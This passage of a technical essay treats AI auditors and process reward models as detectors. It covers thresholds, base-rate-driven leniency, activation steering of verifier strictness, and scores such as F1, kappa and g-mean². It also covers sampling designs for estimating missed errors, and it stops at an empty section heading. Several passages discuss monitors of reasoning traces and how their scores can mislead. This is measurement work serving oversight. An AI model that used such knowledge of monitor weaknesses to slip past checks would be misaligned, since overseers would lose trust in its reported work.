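An auditor can also be more lenient than is best for accuracy. Pandit and colleagues found that weak critics passed nearly everything on Hard2Verify. GPT-4.1's error rates on that benchmark imply a d′ of 1.0 and a criterion of 1.6. With 58% of the steps correct, a criterion of about 0.3 would have maximized GPT-4.1's accuracy.

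### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

If a miss is w times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is lower:

t = d′/2 + ln[b / ((1 − b)w)] / d′.

For d′ = 2 and a 95% base rate, the weight has a large effect.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Miss rate | Misses per 1,000 steps | False alarms per 1,000 steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 34 | 6 | 96.0% |
| 5 | 37% | 18 | 45 | 93.6% |
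| 10 | 25% | 12 | 89 | 89.9% |
| 19 | 16% | 8 | 151 | 84.1% |

A weight of 19 cancels the 19-to-1 ratio of correct to wrong steps and returns the threshold to the midpoint. At a 99% base rate, the weight would have to be 99. Lowering the threshold also increases false alarms. At a weight of 19, the auditor raises 151 false alarms while catching 42 errors. Only a more sensitive auditor can reduce both missed errors and false alarms.

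How much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on what happens after the audit. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyse a system that generates many solutions and chooses among those that a scorer passes. Suppose a share p of solutions are right, and the scorer passes every right solution and a share m of the wrong ones. The chance that the chosen solution is right then approaches p / (p + (1 − p)m) as the number of candidates grows. If half the solutions are right and the scorer misses half of the wrong ones, that chance never exceeds 67%. A scorer with false alarms but no misses would only require more candidates, because other right solutions can replace the ones it rejects. This argument applies less well to an auditor judging a single trace.

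### Rare targets in human search

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task much like baggage screening. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when 1% did.

A later paper by Wolfe and colleagues, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), attributed the effect to a shift in the criterion, with no loss of sensitivity. Several attempts to get people to adopt a better criterion failed, but short retraining sessions helped. In these sessions, targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right.

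Some of the extra misses may have been motor errors. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last response, the effect largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in harder, baggage-like images even when they could correct themselves. The effect also occurs among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms showing cancer to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic. Radiologists missed about 30% of them, compared with about 12% in a test where half of the cases showed cancer.

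None of these people were checking arguments. People can also stop a visual search too early, whereas an auditor has to read every step of a trace anyway. Still, a mathematician who has just approved 200 correct steps in a row could plausibly develop the same bias.

### How a base rate could reach a model

People in these experiments learned from experience that targets were rare. A language model that audits each trace in a separate call has no access to earlier traces, so it can't learn the base rate this way. The base rate would have to affect the model through its training, a statement in the prompt, or earlier work left in its context.

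No published experiment seems to have tested the effect directly by giving model auditors the same errors mixed with different shares of correct steps. Comparisons on existing benchmarks can't isolate the effect, because problems with more wrong steps are usually harder too. Each available study tests only part of the explanation.

### Training on mostly correct steps

Process reward models are trained on step labels, most of which are "correct". In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), as in Lightman and colleagues' work, the labels stop at the first error, so each flawed trace has only one step labeled wrong. Even if every trace in the training set had its first error at the fifth step, 80% of the labels would be "correct".

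Agrawal and colleagues count 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset, as correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. *Athena* (2025) classes 76% of the dataset's steps as good, 12% as neutral and 12% as bad.

Developers usually train these models with cross-entropy, a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. The probabilities from a scorer that learned perfectly would therefore reflect the base rate of its training data. Users commonly flag a step when its probability of being correct falls below 0.5, the cut-off that maximises accuracy on data with that base rate. With d′ = 2 and 73.1% of steps correct, the scorer would miss 31% of errors, compared with 16% on balanced data. This leniency would suit new traces with the same share of correct steps but would be excessive for traces with a higher share of errors.

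Agrawal and colleagues list the results of five auditors on PRMBench. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those results with the formulas above.

| Auditor | Wrong steps missed | Correct steps flagged | d′ | Base rate at which its threshold would be the most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% | 0.9 | 75% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.6% | 1.2 | 78% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% | 1.0 | 61% |
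| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% | 1.2 | 61% |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% | 0.7 | 45% |

The auditors' miss rates range from 26% to 79%, mostly because their thresholds differ. They are all about equally poor at telling correct steps from wrong ones. GenPRM-7B misses the fewest errors but has the lowest d′.

The two most lenient scorers have thresholds that would suit a base rate of 75% to 78%, close to PRM800K's. This fits the idea that scorers' leniency comes from their training data, but it could be a coincidence. GenPRM-7B doesn't fit that idea, and it is an exception to Agrawal and colleagues' claim that existing models consistently over-predict correct steps.

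PRISM trains a scorer on pairs of steps that follow the same partial solution, one correct and one wrong, and rewards it for scoring the correct step higher. Of the roughly 220,000 pairs, about 26,000 came from the labels in PRM800K. PRISM's developers made most of the others by taking a later step from a solution and treating it as wrong because it came too early. PRISM reduced the miss rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. But it changed the loss, the examples and the order of training together, so the improvement doesn't show how many of the original misses came from the imbalance.

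A simpler remedy is to give errors more weight in training. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier, to detect wrong steps using data in which 26% of steps were wrong. Each wrong step counted three times as much as a correct one, so that the probe wouldn't just learn to label every step correct. This multiplier is the weight w in the threshold formula, and setting it to three almost exactly offsets the 2.8 correct steps for each wrong one. The paper reports similar results for weights from 2 to 5.

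Athena instead repeated training examples that contained errors, then had the scorer choose the best of eight answers to visual mathematics questions. Accuracy was 74.8% without repetition, 75.2% with two or five copies, and 74.9% with ten. The small gain is only weak evidence of how many errors the scorer misses, because choosing the best of eight depends only on how the scorer ranks the answers. A scorer could become much more lenient toward every answer and still choose the same one each time.

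### Telling a model how common errors are

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, though the task was to spot AI-written text. Laubrock asked six open-weight models, before and after the post-training that turns them into assistants, whether a person or an AI had written each of several German texts. In the prompt, he told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI.

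Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion could not move. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the answers weren't close to uniform, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while sensitivity shifted reliably in only three.

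The size of the shift was less sensible. Under the threshold formula, an ideal observer's log odds for each text should move by ln 16, or 2.77, when the share goes from 20% to 80%. Before post-training, the models moved by 6% to 51% of that amount. Afterwards, five of the six moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The wording of the sentence also affected the shift. Naming the human share first reduced it from 10.65 to 5.61 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B.

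An auditor that reads "about 95% of these steps are correct" may become far more lenient than that number justifies. The models tested had at most 12 billion parameters and were often no better than chance at the task, so the effect sizes probably don't apply to strong auditors of mathematics.

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives examples from proofreading. GPT-4o reported one of the four grammatical errors in one passage. When the prompt suggested there were six, it reported six, but the five additions were trivial or not errors at all. On another passage with four errors, a Claude model reported eleven when the prompt suggested no number and two when it suggested two. But Gemini 2.5 Flash reported only two errors in a passage that had three, even though the prompt suggested five. A stated number of errors can act as a quota, which is a cruder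 effect than making the model more or less strict.

### Measuring and steering strictness

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, changed how readily a model flags errors by altering its internal activity. They had a critic check each of a set of flawed solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions where it sometimes passed everything and sometimes found the first error. They then compared the critic's hidden states (the numbers the network computes internally) at the paragraph break just before it discussed the wrong step. They used the average difference in hidden states between the two outcomes as a direction for "stricter", and derived a direction for "more lenient" in the same way from error-free solutions.

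On the MATH part of ProcessBench, adding the strict direction at every paragraph break reduced the number of flawed solutions that Qwen3-8B passed as fully correct by up to a third. Adding the lenient direction reduced the number of clean solutions it rejected by up to 56.5%. Each direction made the other kind of error more common, as a change of threshold would. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model's verdict is often fixed before it writes the paragraph that justifies it.

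Asking auditors to be strict has a similar drawback. On Hard2Verify, a prompt that told Qwen3-8B to be more critical raised the share of flawed proofs in which it found the first error from 12.8% to 18.0%, but lowered the share of clean proofs it passed from 94.0% to 78.6%. Laddha and colleagues found that "strict" and "lenient" personas changed the accuracy of their best small judges by at most 0.55%. However, accuracy could have stayed nearly the same while misses and false alarms moved in opposite directions. These judges also had the reference answer, which left few close calls for strictness to affect.

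Zhou and colleagues got better results by steering selectively. Their method estimates whether a solution is likely to be correct, then makes the critic stricter on doubtful solutions and more lenient on promising ones. With FARE-20B, a critic trained for evaluation, this raised the share of first errors found on Hard2Verify from 28.5% to 37.3% and the share of clean proofs passed from 76.2% to 81.0%, whereas moving a single threshold couldn't improve both.

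In effect, the method gives every solution its own base rate. This makes sense for overall performance, but it makes auditors more lenient toward solutions that look correct, so a subtle error in a convincing solution might become harder to catch.

### Earlier audits in the context

An auditor's threshold can also shift because of what it did earlier in the conversation. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) tested this with 929 clean and 929 flawed solutions from ProcessBench, matched by problem source. Before some requests, they inserted a completed exchange in which the same model had audited and repaired a solution to a different problem. The text of the request itself stayed exactly the same. As a control, they inserted an exchange of the same length that was not about auditing.

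With the earlier audit in context, all three models raised false alarms less often than in the control, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across the five wordings of the request. The team also measured how often the models flagged the flawed solutions, to see whether they had become more discerning or only more lenient. The table compares audits with no earlier exchange to audits after the models' own audit and repair, under the main wording.

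| Model | Clean solutions flagged, before → after | Flawed solutions flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 90.1% → 88.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 96.9% → 95.7% |

The criterion moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and 13 of these shifts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ remained significant after correction, but the test for d′ was half as sensitive, and 13 of the 15 estimated changes were slightly positive, so a small improvement in discrimination is possible.

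The leniency mostly helped here because these auditors already flagged too much. The team read 50 of Ministral's original false alarms and judged 41 to be simply wrong. In one, the model marked a multiplication as correct but still flagged how the solution handled the units. The same shift would make an auditor worse if it was already too lenient.

The effect also seems to depend on the model. The team excluded two Gemma models from the main analysis after they failed a check of whether their false-alarm rates responded to the framing of the request. In one of them, an earlier audit slightly increased false alarms.

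These results concern context and don't show that the models adjusted to a base rate. The mix of clean and flawed solutions was part of the design, and a model that saw one solution per request couldn't observe it. A model that treated the earlier exchange as a sign of how common errors are should have flagged more after an audit that found an error. But Ministral's false-alarm rate was 4 to 6 points lower after an audit of a flawed solution than after an audit of a clean one. Mazaheri and Mazaheri still don't rule out an effect of the base rate, because the earlier solutions also differed in content and difficulty.

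They contrast their result with Temkit's *AMEL* (2026), which found that models' judgements drift towards the tone of the preceding conversation. An auditor that kept all its verdicts in context would mostly see passes when most steps are correct, so this drift could make it more lenient. But Temkit found the same drift after 5 earlier turns as after 50. A model estimating how common errors are should instead grow more confident with more examples. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could keep the number of earlier verdicts fixed, vary how many reported errors, and then give every auditor the same correct and wrong steps.

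## Which scores reveal missed errors

An auditor's threshold can change while its skill stays the same, so a reader needs to know the miss rate, which is the share of errors the auditor misses, at the threshold it uses. Many papers instead report a single number that combines misses with false alarms, and some of these numbers look good even for auditors that miss most errors.

### What each score measures

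All the common scores come from four counts: errors caught (C), errors missed (M), false alarms (A) and correct steps passed (P).

| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (C + P) / all steps | How often is a verdict right? |
| Recall on errors | C / (C + M), or 1 − miss rate | What share of errors does the auditor catch? |
| Precision of flags | C / (C + A) | How likely is a flagged step to be wrong? |
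| F1 on errors | 2C / (2C + A + M) | Are precision and recall both high? |
| Matthews correlation | (CP − AM) / √[(C + A)(C + M)(P + A)(P + M)] | How closely do the verdicts follow the labels? |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | How far does agreement exceed chance? |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the two rates | How well does the auditor do if errors and correct steps count equally? |
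| Harmonic mean of the two rates | 2 × product / sum | Are both rates high? |
| Product of the two rates (g-mean²) | one rate × the other | Are both rates high? |

The "two rates" are the share of wrong steps caught and the share of correct steps passed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean is never above the ordinary mean, and it falls towards zero if either number does.

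### One auditor at three base rates

Suppose an auditor misses 70% of wrong steps and flags 2% of correct ones. The table shows its results on three sets of 10,000 steps, each with a different share of correct steps.

| | 60% correct | 95% correct | 99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 1,200 | 150 | 30 |
| Errors missed | 2,800 | 350 | 70 |
| False alarms | 120 | 190 | 198 |
| Accuracy | 70.8% | 94.6% | 97.3% |
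| Precision of flags | 91% | 44% | 13% |
| F1 on errors | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| F1 on correct steps | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Harmonic mean of the two rates | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Product of the two rates | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

As the share of correct steps rises, accuracy rises and F1 on errors falls, though the auditor judges steps equally well in every column. Researchers who tested it on mostly correct steps could report either a high accuracy or a low F1. Only the last three scores allow a fair comparison between datasets with different base rates, and only if the errors are equally hard to catch.

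F1 on errors does not depend on P, the number of correct steps the auditor passes. If researchers added 10,000 trivial steps to the 95% set and the auditor passed them all, its accuracy would rise from 94.6% to 97.3%, but its F1 on errors would stay at 0.36. This makes F1 on errors useful when traces contain a lot of padding.

However, F1 and other scores that combine misses with false alarms can't replace the miss rate, because different mixes of the two can give the same score. On the 95% set, an auditor that missed 20% of errors and flagged 14% of correct steps would also have an F1 of 0.36. Similarly, a balanced accuracy of 0.64 could equally come from an auditor that missed 36% of errors and flagged 36% of correct steps.

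### High agreement and low kappa

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected if two judges gave verdicts at random, each at its usual frequencies. On the 95% set, the auditor flags 3.4% of steps and the reference labels mark 5% as wrong. Random verdicts at those frequencies would agree on 91.9% of steps. The actual agreement is 94.6%, which is 2.7 points above chance out of a possible 8.1, so kappa is 0.33.

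*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) gives an example of how far raw agreement can mislead. The models in the study solved grade-school problems with a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong result. A simple detector treated a repeated calculation as a sign that the model had checked a result, so a "positive" here is a check, not an error. One of the researchers reviewed 81 traces and agreed with the detector on 67, or 82.7%, but kappa was only 0.29.

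The reviewer found no check in 75 of the 81 traces. A detector that never reported one would therefore have agreed with the reviewer on 92.6% of the traces, but its kappa would have been zero.

The low kappa came mostly from false alarms. The detector reported a check in 12 traces that had none, often because a model stuck in a loop had repeated a calculation, and it missed two real checks. These counts imply that it found four of the six real checks and that only four of the 16 checks it reported were real. Its balanced accuracy of 0.75 makes it look much better than its kappa of 0.29 does. Six checks are also far too few to estimate a miss rate, since the 95% confidence interval for two misses out of six is about 4% to 78%.

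The reviewer chose the traces by hand and could see the detector's labels, which probably raised the agreement. Two other people labelled 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing the detector's labels, and their kappas with the detector were 0.28 and −0.18. But their kappa with each other was only 0.29, so the low values partly reflect how hard it is to decide what counts as a check.

Kappa can also be undefined. On a different question, the reviewer and the detector agreed on all 18 traces, but every label was the same, so the agreement expected by chance was also 100% and calculating kappa would have required dividing by zero.

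### When correct steps are the positive class

F1 is a particularly poor guide to missed errors when correct steps are the positive class. An auditor that passes every step has 100% recall on correct steps and precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b). When 95% of steps are correct, this is 0.97, slightly higher than the example auditor's F1.

This problem affects results on PRMBench. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so about 84% of steps are correct. An auditor that passed every step would have an accuracy of 0.84 and an F1 on correct steps of 0.91.

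Ling and colleagues used 600 PRMBench items in a pilot study for CRAFT, their method of combining traces. The table shows the results when the auditors did not have the right answer.

| Auditor | F1 on correct steps | Step accuracy | First errors located | Wrong steps caught | F1 on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
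| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest F1 on correct steps and the highest step accuracy, but it catches the fewest wrong steps and locates the fewest first errors. It misses about half of the errors. If the sample resembles the full benchmark, all four auditors score lower on both F1 on correct steps and step accuracy than an auditor that marks every step correct.

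The choice between F1 on correct steps and F1 on errors also affects what the pilot seems to show. Ling and colleagues asked whether having the right answer helps a model judge reasoning, and they cite GPT-5.4-nano as a case where it hurt. On items with redundant or circular steps, which PRMBench counts as wrong, the model's F1 on correct steps fell from 0.77 to 0.72 once it had the answer. But it caught 60% of the wrong steps, up from 52%, and its F1 on errors stayed at 0.38. The model had become stricter, so it also marked more correct steps as wrong. Whether that counts as harm depends on what the audit is for.

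PRMBench's official score, PRMScore, averages the F1 on correct steps and the F1 on errors. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) instead describes the two parts as F1 scores on flawed and error-free solutions. However, averaging the two step-level F1 scores with equal weight reproduces several of the published results, including the two below.

| Scorer | Wrong steps missed | Correct steps flagged | PRMScore | Harmonic mean of the two rates |
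|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% | 60.0 | 34.7 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 51.6% | 20.9% | 60.5 | 60.0 |

The larger model misses far fewer errors, but its PRMScore is only half a point higher because it also raises more false alarms. On a benchmark where 84% of steps are correct, those false alarms lower both F1 scores considerably.

Another common test has a scorer choose the best of several answers, but it reveals even less about missed errors. Song and colleagues ranked seven process reward models by how well they chose among eight candidate answers, and the ranking was almost uncorrelated with PRMScore (−0.05). Math-Shepherd-7B picked right answers slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (74.3% against 73.4%), although its PRMScore was much lower (47.0 against 65.5). The seven models' averages on this test differed by less than three points, so their order may be partly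 noise.

### Two scores called F1

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues report the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on error-free ones. They call this score "F1", though it differs from the ordinary F1. Pandit and colleagues use the same formula for Hard2Verify but call it "Balanced F1" to avoid confusion.

The difference between Balanced F1 and ordinary F1 on errors is easy to overlook on data with many errors. On Hard2Verify, where 58% of steps are correct, GPT-4.1 has a Balanced F1 of 0.25 and an ordinary F1 on errors of 0.24. Its ordinary F1 on correct steps is 0.75. In the example with three base rates, Balanced F1 and ordinary F1 on errors are also nearly equal when 60% of steps are correct (0.46 and 0.45), but when 99% are correct, they are 0.46 and 0.18.

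The harmonic mean reveals a gap between an auditor's two rates better than balanced accuracy does. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy on Hard2Verify is 0.56, which could also come from an auditor that is mediocre on both rates. Its Balanced F1 of 0.25 shows that one rate must be very low, but not which one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged nearly every trace in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues and missed almost no errors, yet its harmonic mean is 0.14, even lower than GPT-4.1's.

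### The product of the two rates

Research on monitoring reasoning traces often uses g-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues chose it over F1 because F1 ignores the negative cases that a monitor gets right, while g-mean² treats both classes alike. In one of their tasks, a monitor predicted from part of a trace whether the model was about to stop reasoning. Half of the cases were positive, and the GPT-5.2 version of the monitor labeled every case positive. Its F1 on the positive cases would be 0.67, but its g-mean² is zero.

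*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a variant for experiments in which some prompts contain a cue that might influence the model's answer. It measures false alarms separately with and without the cue, so a monitor can't score well by flagging whenever the cue is present and never otherwise. A monitor that always or never flags also scores zero here.

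Ivanova and colleagues treat 0.25 as the chance level, because a monitor that flags at random half the time gets 0.5 on both rates. But flags can still be informative when the product is lower. GPT-4.1's product on Hard2Verify is only 0.14, yet its flags were about eight times as common on wrong steps as on correct ones, whereas random flags would be equally common on both.

The same applies to a harmonic mean below 0.5. Balanced accuracy tests more cleanly whether flags carry any information, because an auditor that flags at random scores 0.5 on average, no matter how often it flags.

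### Curves over all thresholds

All the scores so far describe an auditor at one threshold. If the auditor gives each step a number instead of a verdict, researchers can try every threshold and plot the results.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of errors caught against the false-alarm rate. The area under it, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones, and like d′ it doesn't depend on the threshold. An auditor can therefore have a good AUC and a very high miss rate. The example auditor misses 70% of errors, but its AUC would be 0.86 if its evidence followed the two normal distributions of signal detection theory.

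Ivanova and colleagues report AUC alongside g-mean² because g-mean² depends on how well they tuned the threshold. Their stopping task shows why both are useful. On material like that used for tuning, monitors that gave a confidence score had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.62, so they ranked cases slightly better than chance. But even at the best threshold found in tuning, they output "yes" for 67% or 76% of cases.

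A precision-recall curve plots the precision of flags against the share of errors caught, so it depends on the base rate. With the same evidence, the example auditor could use a lower threshold to catch 78% of errors while flagging 22% of correct steps. Those rates look respectable on an ROC curve, but only 16% of the flags would be right when 95% of steps are correct, and only 3% when 99% are. The baseline also differs, because an auditor that flags at random has a precision equal to the share of wrong steps, which is 5% in the first case and 1% in the second.

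An audit in practice needs one threshold, so neither curve describes it. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the test results, or they will pick one that suits the test set. *OwlSight* (2026), which presents a monitor for reasoning traces, sets a single threshold on separate validation data and uses it for all 11 categories of its test.

### Locating the first error

In a strict test, the auditor must name the first wrong step. Pandit and colleagues used the harmonic mean to score both this task and the verdicts on each step and on the whole proof in Hard2Verify.

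| Auditor | Each step | Whole proof | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |

Gpt-oss-20B is nearly as good as Gemini at judging whole proofs but worse at the other two tasks. Scoring auditors on the exact location of an error removes most of the credit they would otherwise get for flagging a flawed proof at the wrong step.

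An auditor that fails to locate the first error hasn't always missed it. It may have accepted the whole trace, flagged a correct step before the error, or accepted the first error and flagged a later step. In the second case, it might also have caught the error if the task had allowed more than one answer. Papers that report location scores should count these outcomes separately. Location scores also ignore any errors after the first.

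Scores also depend on the form of the question. Pandit and colleagues compared asking directly for the first error with asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first step marked wrong. The second method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and gpt-oss-20B's from 45.3 to 57.8, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. They suggest that asking for a verdict on every step makes models inspect each step more closely, which mainly helps the stronger models.

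### The workload of false alarms

One objection to scores that ignore the base rate is that they don't show how much review work an auditor creates. The example auditor's balanced accuracy is 0.64 in every column, but its flags are much less useful when errors are rare. When 60% of steps are correct, a reviewer who checks every flag finds ten errors for every false alarm. When 99% are correct, the reviewer goes through more than six false alarms for each error. Someone paying for that review has good reason to prefer precision or F1.

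The objection is right about what users need, but precision measured on a test set answers it only if the test set has the same base rate as the real traces. The precision of 91% measured at a 60% base rate would badly mislead someone whose traces are 99% correct. It is better to report the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f, along with the base rate b of the test data. Users can then put in their own base rate:

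precision of flags = (1 − b)(1 − m) / [(1 − b)(1 − m) + bf].

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, follows much the same practice for models that check code, and argues that a recall figure is "not portable without its false-positive rate". In one experiment, an auditor read each scientific program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if any reading found a blocking fault. The auditor flagged 87.7% of defective programs and 68.7% of correct ones. It sometimes objected that a program written for one step of a problem didn't solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the task to focus on the single step, the auditor flagged 72.8% of defective programs and 36.0% of correct ones.

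The new wording was worse by miss rate, which rose from 12% to 27%, but better by balanced accuracy, which rose from 0.60 to 0.68. Suppose 95% of a user's programs are correct and each wording's miss and false-alarm rates stay the same. In 1,000 programs, the original wording would catch 44 of the 50 defective ones and raise 653 false alarms, while the new one would catch 36 and raise 342. The user can decide whether catching about seven more defective programs with the original wording is worth reviewing some 311 more false alarms.

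## How to measure misses when errors are rare

All the scores in the previous section require a count of the errors the auditor missed, which is impossible to get in many audits. Suppose an auditor flags 300 of 10,000 steps, and people review the flags and confirm 150 as errors, so the precision is 50%. Nobody has reviewed the 9,700 steps that the auditor passed, so the miss rate could be anything from zero to nearly 100%.

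Statisticians call this verification bias, because the auditor's verdict determines which steps get a true label. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out what such labels establish without further assumptions. The unreviewed steps might all be correct or all be wrong, so in this example the share of correct steps could be anywhere from 1.5% to 98.5%.

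An auditor's low flag rate doesn't show that errors are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge (a language model that grades outputs) that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a company's transaction agents. When such a judge flags nothing, no one can put an upper limit on the true error rate until people check some cases independently.

### Random review of passed steps

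Auditors can measure misses by reviewing a random sample of the passed steps. If a share q of the passed steps are wrong, a sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if the n sampled steps contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the share of passed steps that are wrong is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

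The table applies the rule to the 9,700 passed steps, with 150 errors already confirmed among the flags.

| Passed steps reviewed, all correct | Upper bound on share wrong | Misses still possible | Miss rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 291 | 66% |
| 300 | 1% | 97 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 16% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 6% |

After 300 clean reviews, the false omission rate is almost certainly below 1%, but the miss rate could still be high. If 1% of 9,700 steps were missed errors, that would be 97 misses out of 247 errors, a miss rate of 39%. Reviews are also slow. At the 16 minutes a step that Hard2Verify's annotators needed, 300 reviews take 80 hours and 3,000 take 800.

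The estimate is still imprecise when the sample contains a few errors. If 3 of the 300 steps are wrong, the best estimate is again 97 misses, but the 95% interval runs from about 20 to 281, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 12% to 65%.

The rule also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80% of the errors that the auditor passed, the upper limit on misses after 300 clean reviews rises from 97 to 121. Hiding the auditor's verdicts from the reviewers helps. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls people's labels towards it. Mixing flagged and passed steps in random order removes this cue. It also makes errors more common among the steps they review, which may keep reviewers from becoming lenient, as people do when searching for rare targets.

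### Sampling more where errors are likely

Random review is inefficient when most passed steps are routine. Reviewers can instead divide the passed steps into groups, sample some groups more heavily, and weight each group's error rate by the group's size. The groups could depend on how close the auditor's score was to its threshold, whether a second auditor objected, or whether the step makes a decision or only does arithmetic.

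Suppose the auditor passed 970 steps with some doubt and 8,730 with confidence, and people review 150 of each.

| Passed steps | Number | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 970 | 150 | 9 | 58 |
| Confident | 8,730 | 150 | 1 | 58 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10 | 116 |

Without weighting, the 10 errors in 300 reviews would give an estimate of 323 misses, almost three times too many. With weighting, each error among the doubtful steps counts as about 6 misses, and the one error among the confident steps counts as 58. If the reviewers had not happened to draw that step, the estimate would have been half as large, though the rule of three would still have given an upper limit of 175 misses in the confident group.

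An auditor can therefore easily sample the doubtful steps too heavily. To get the most precise estimate, the auditor should sample each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels, √(q(1 − q)), where q is the group's error rate. At the error rates in the table, the sample would contain about 73 doubtful steps and 227 confident ones. The doubtful steps are nine times as likely to be wrong, but this plan samples them at only about three times the rate, because the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of q when q is small.

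Choi and colleagues simulated such audits on GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, taking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Sampling in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points. The best possible allocation, which requires knowing the answers in advance, reduced it only slightly further, to 2.41. The confidence scores were badly calibrated, but this didn't bias the estimates because random sampling within each group is enough to prevent bias.

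### Steps from the same problem

Steps from one problem share its difficulty and pitfalls, so ten steps from one trace provide less information than one step from each of ten traces. If k steps come from each problem and their labels have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With ten steps from each of 30 problems and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.8, so the 300 steps provide about as much information as 107 independent ones. If a review of all 300 found no misses, the upper bound on misses would then be roughly 270 instead of 97.

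Confidence intervals should account for traces that come from the same question. Yeadon and colleagues had three traces for each of their 79 physics questions, so they resampled whole questions. Resampling single traces would have made the intervals too narrow. They drew 79 questions at random with replacement, kept all the traces for each question drawn, and recalculated every result. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the values for each result as its interval.

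This method fails when the reviewers find no errors, because every resample also contains none and the interval runs from zero to zero. In that case the rule of three is still usable, with the number of problems as a cautious value for n.

Spreading the sample over many problems slows the review, since a reviewer usually has to read everything before a step to judge it. Reviewing whole traces takes less time per step but gives less information per step. Whole traces may still be the better choice if reading the earlier steps takes most of the time.

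### Correcting for a judge's error rates

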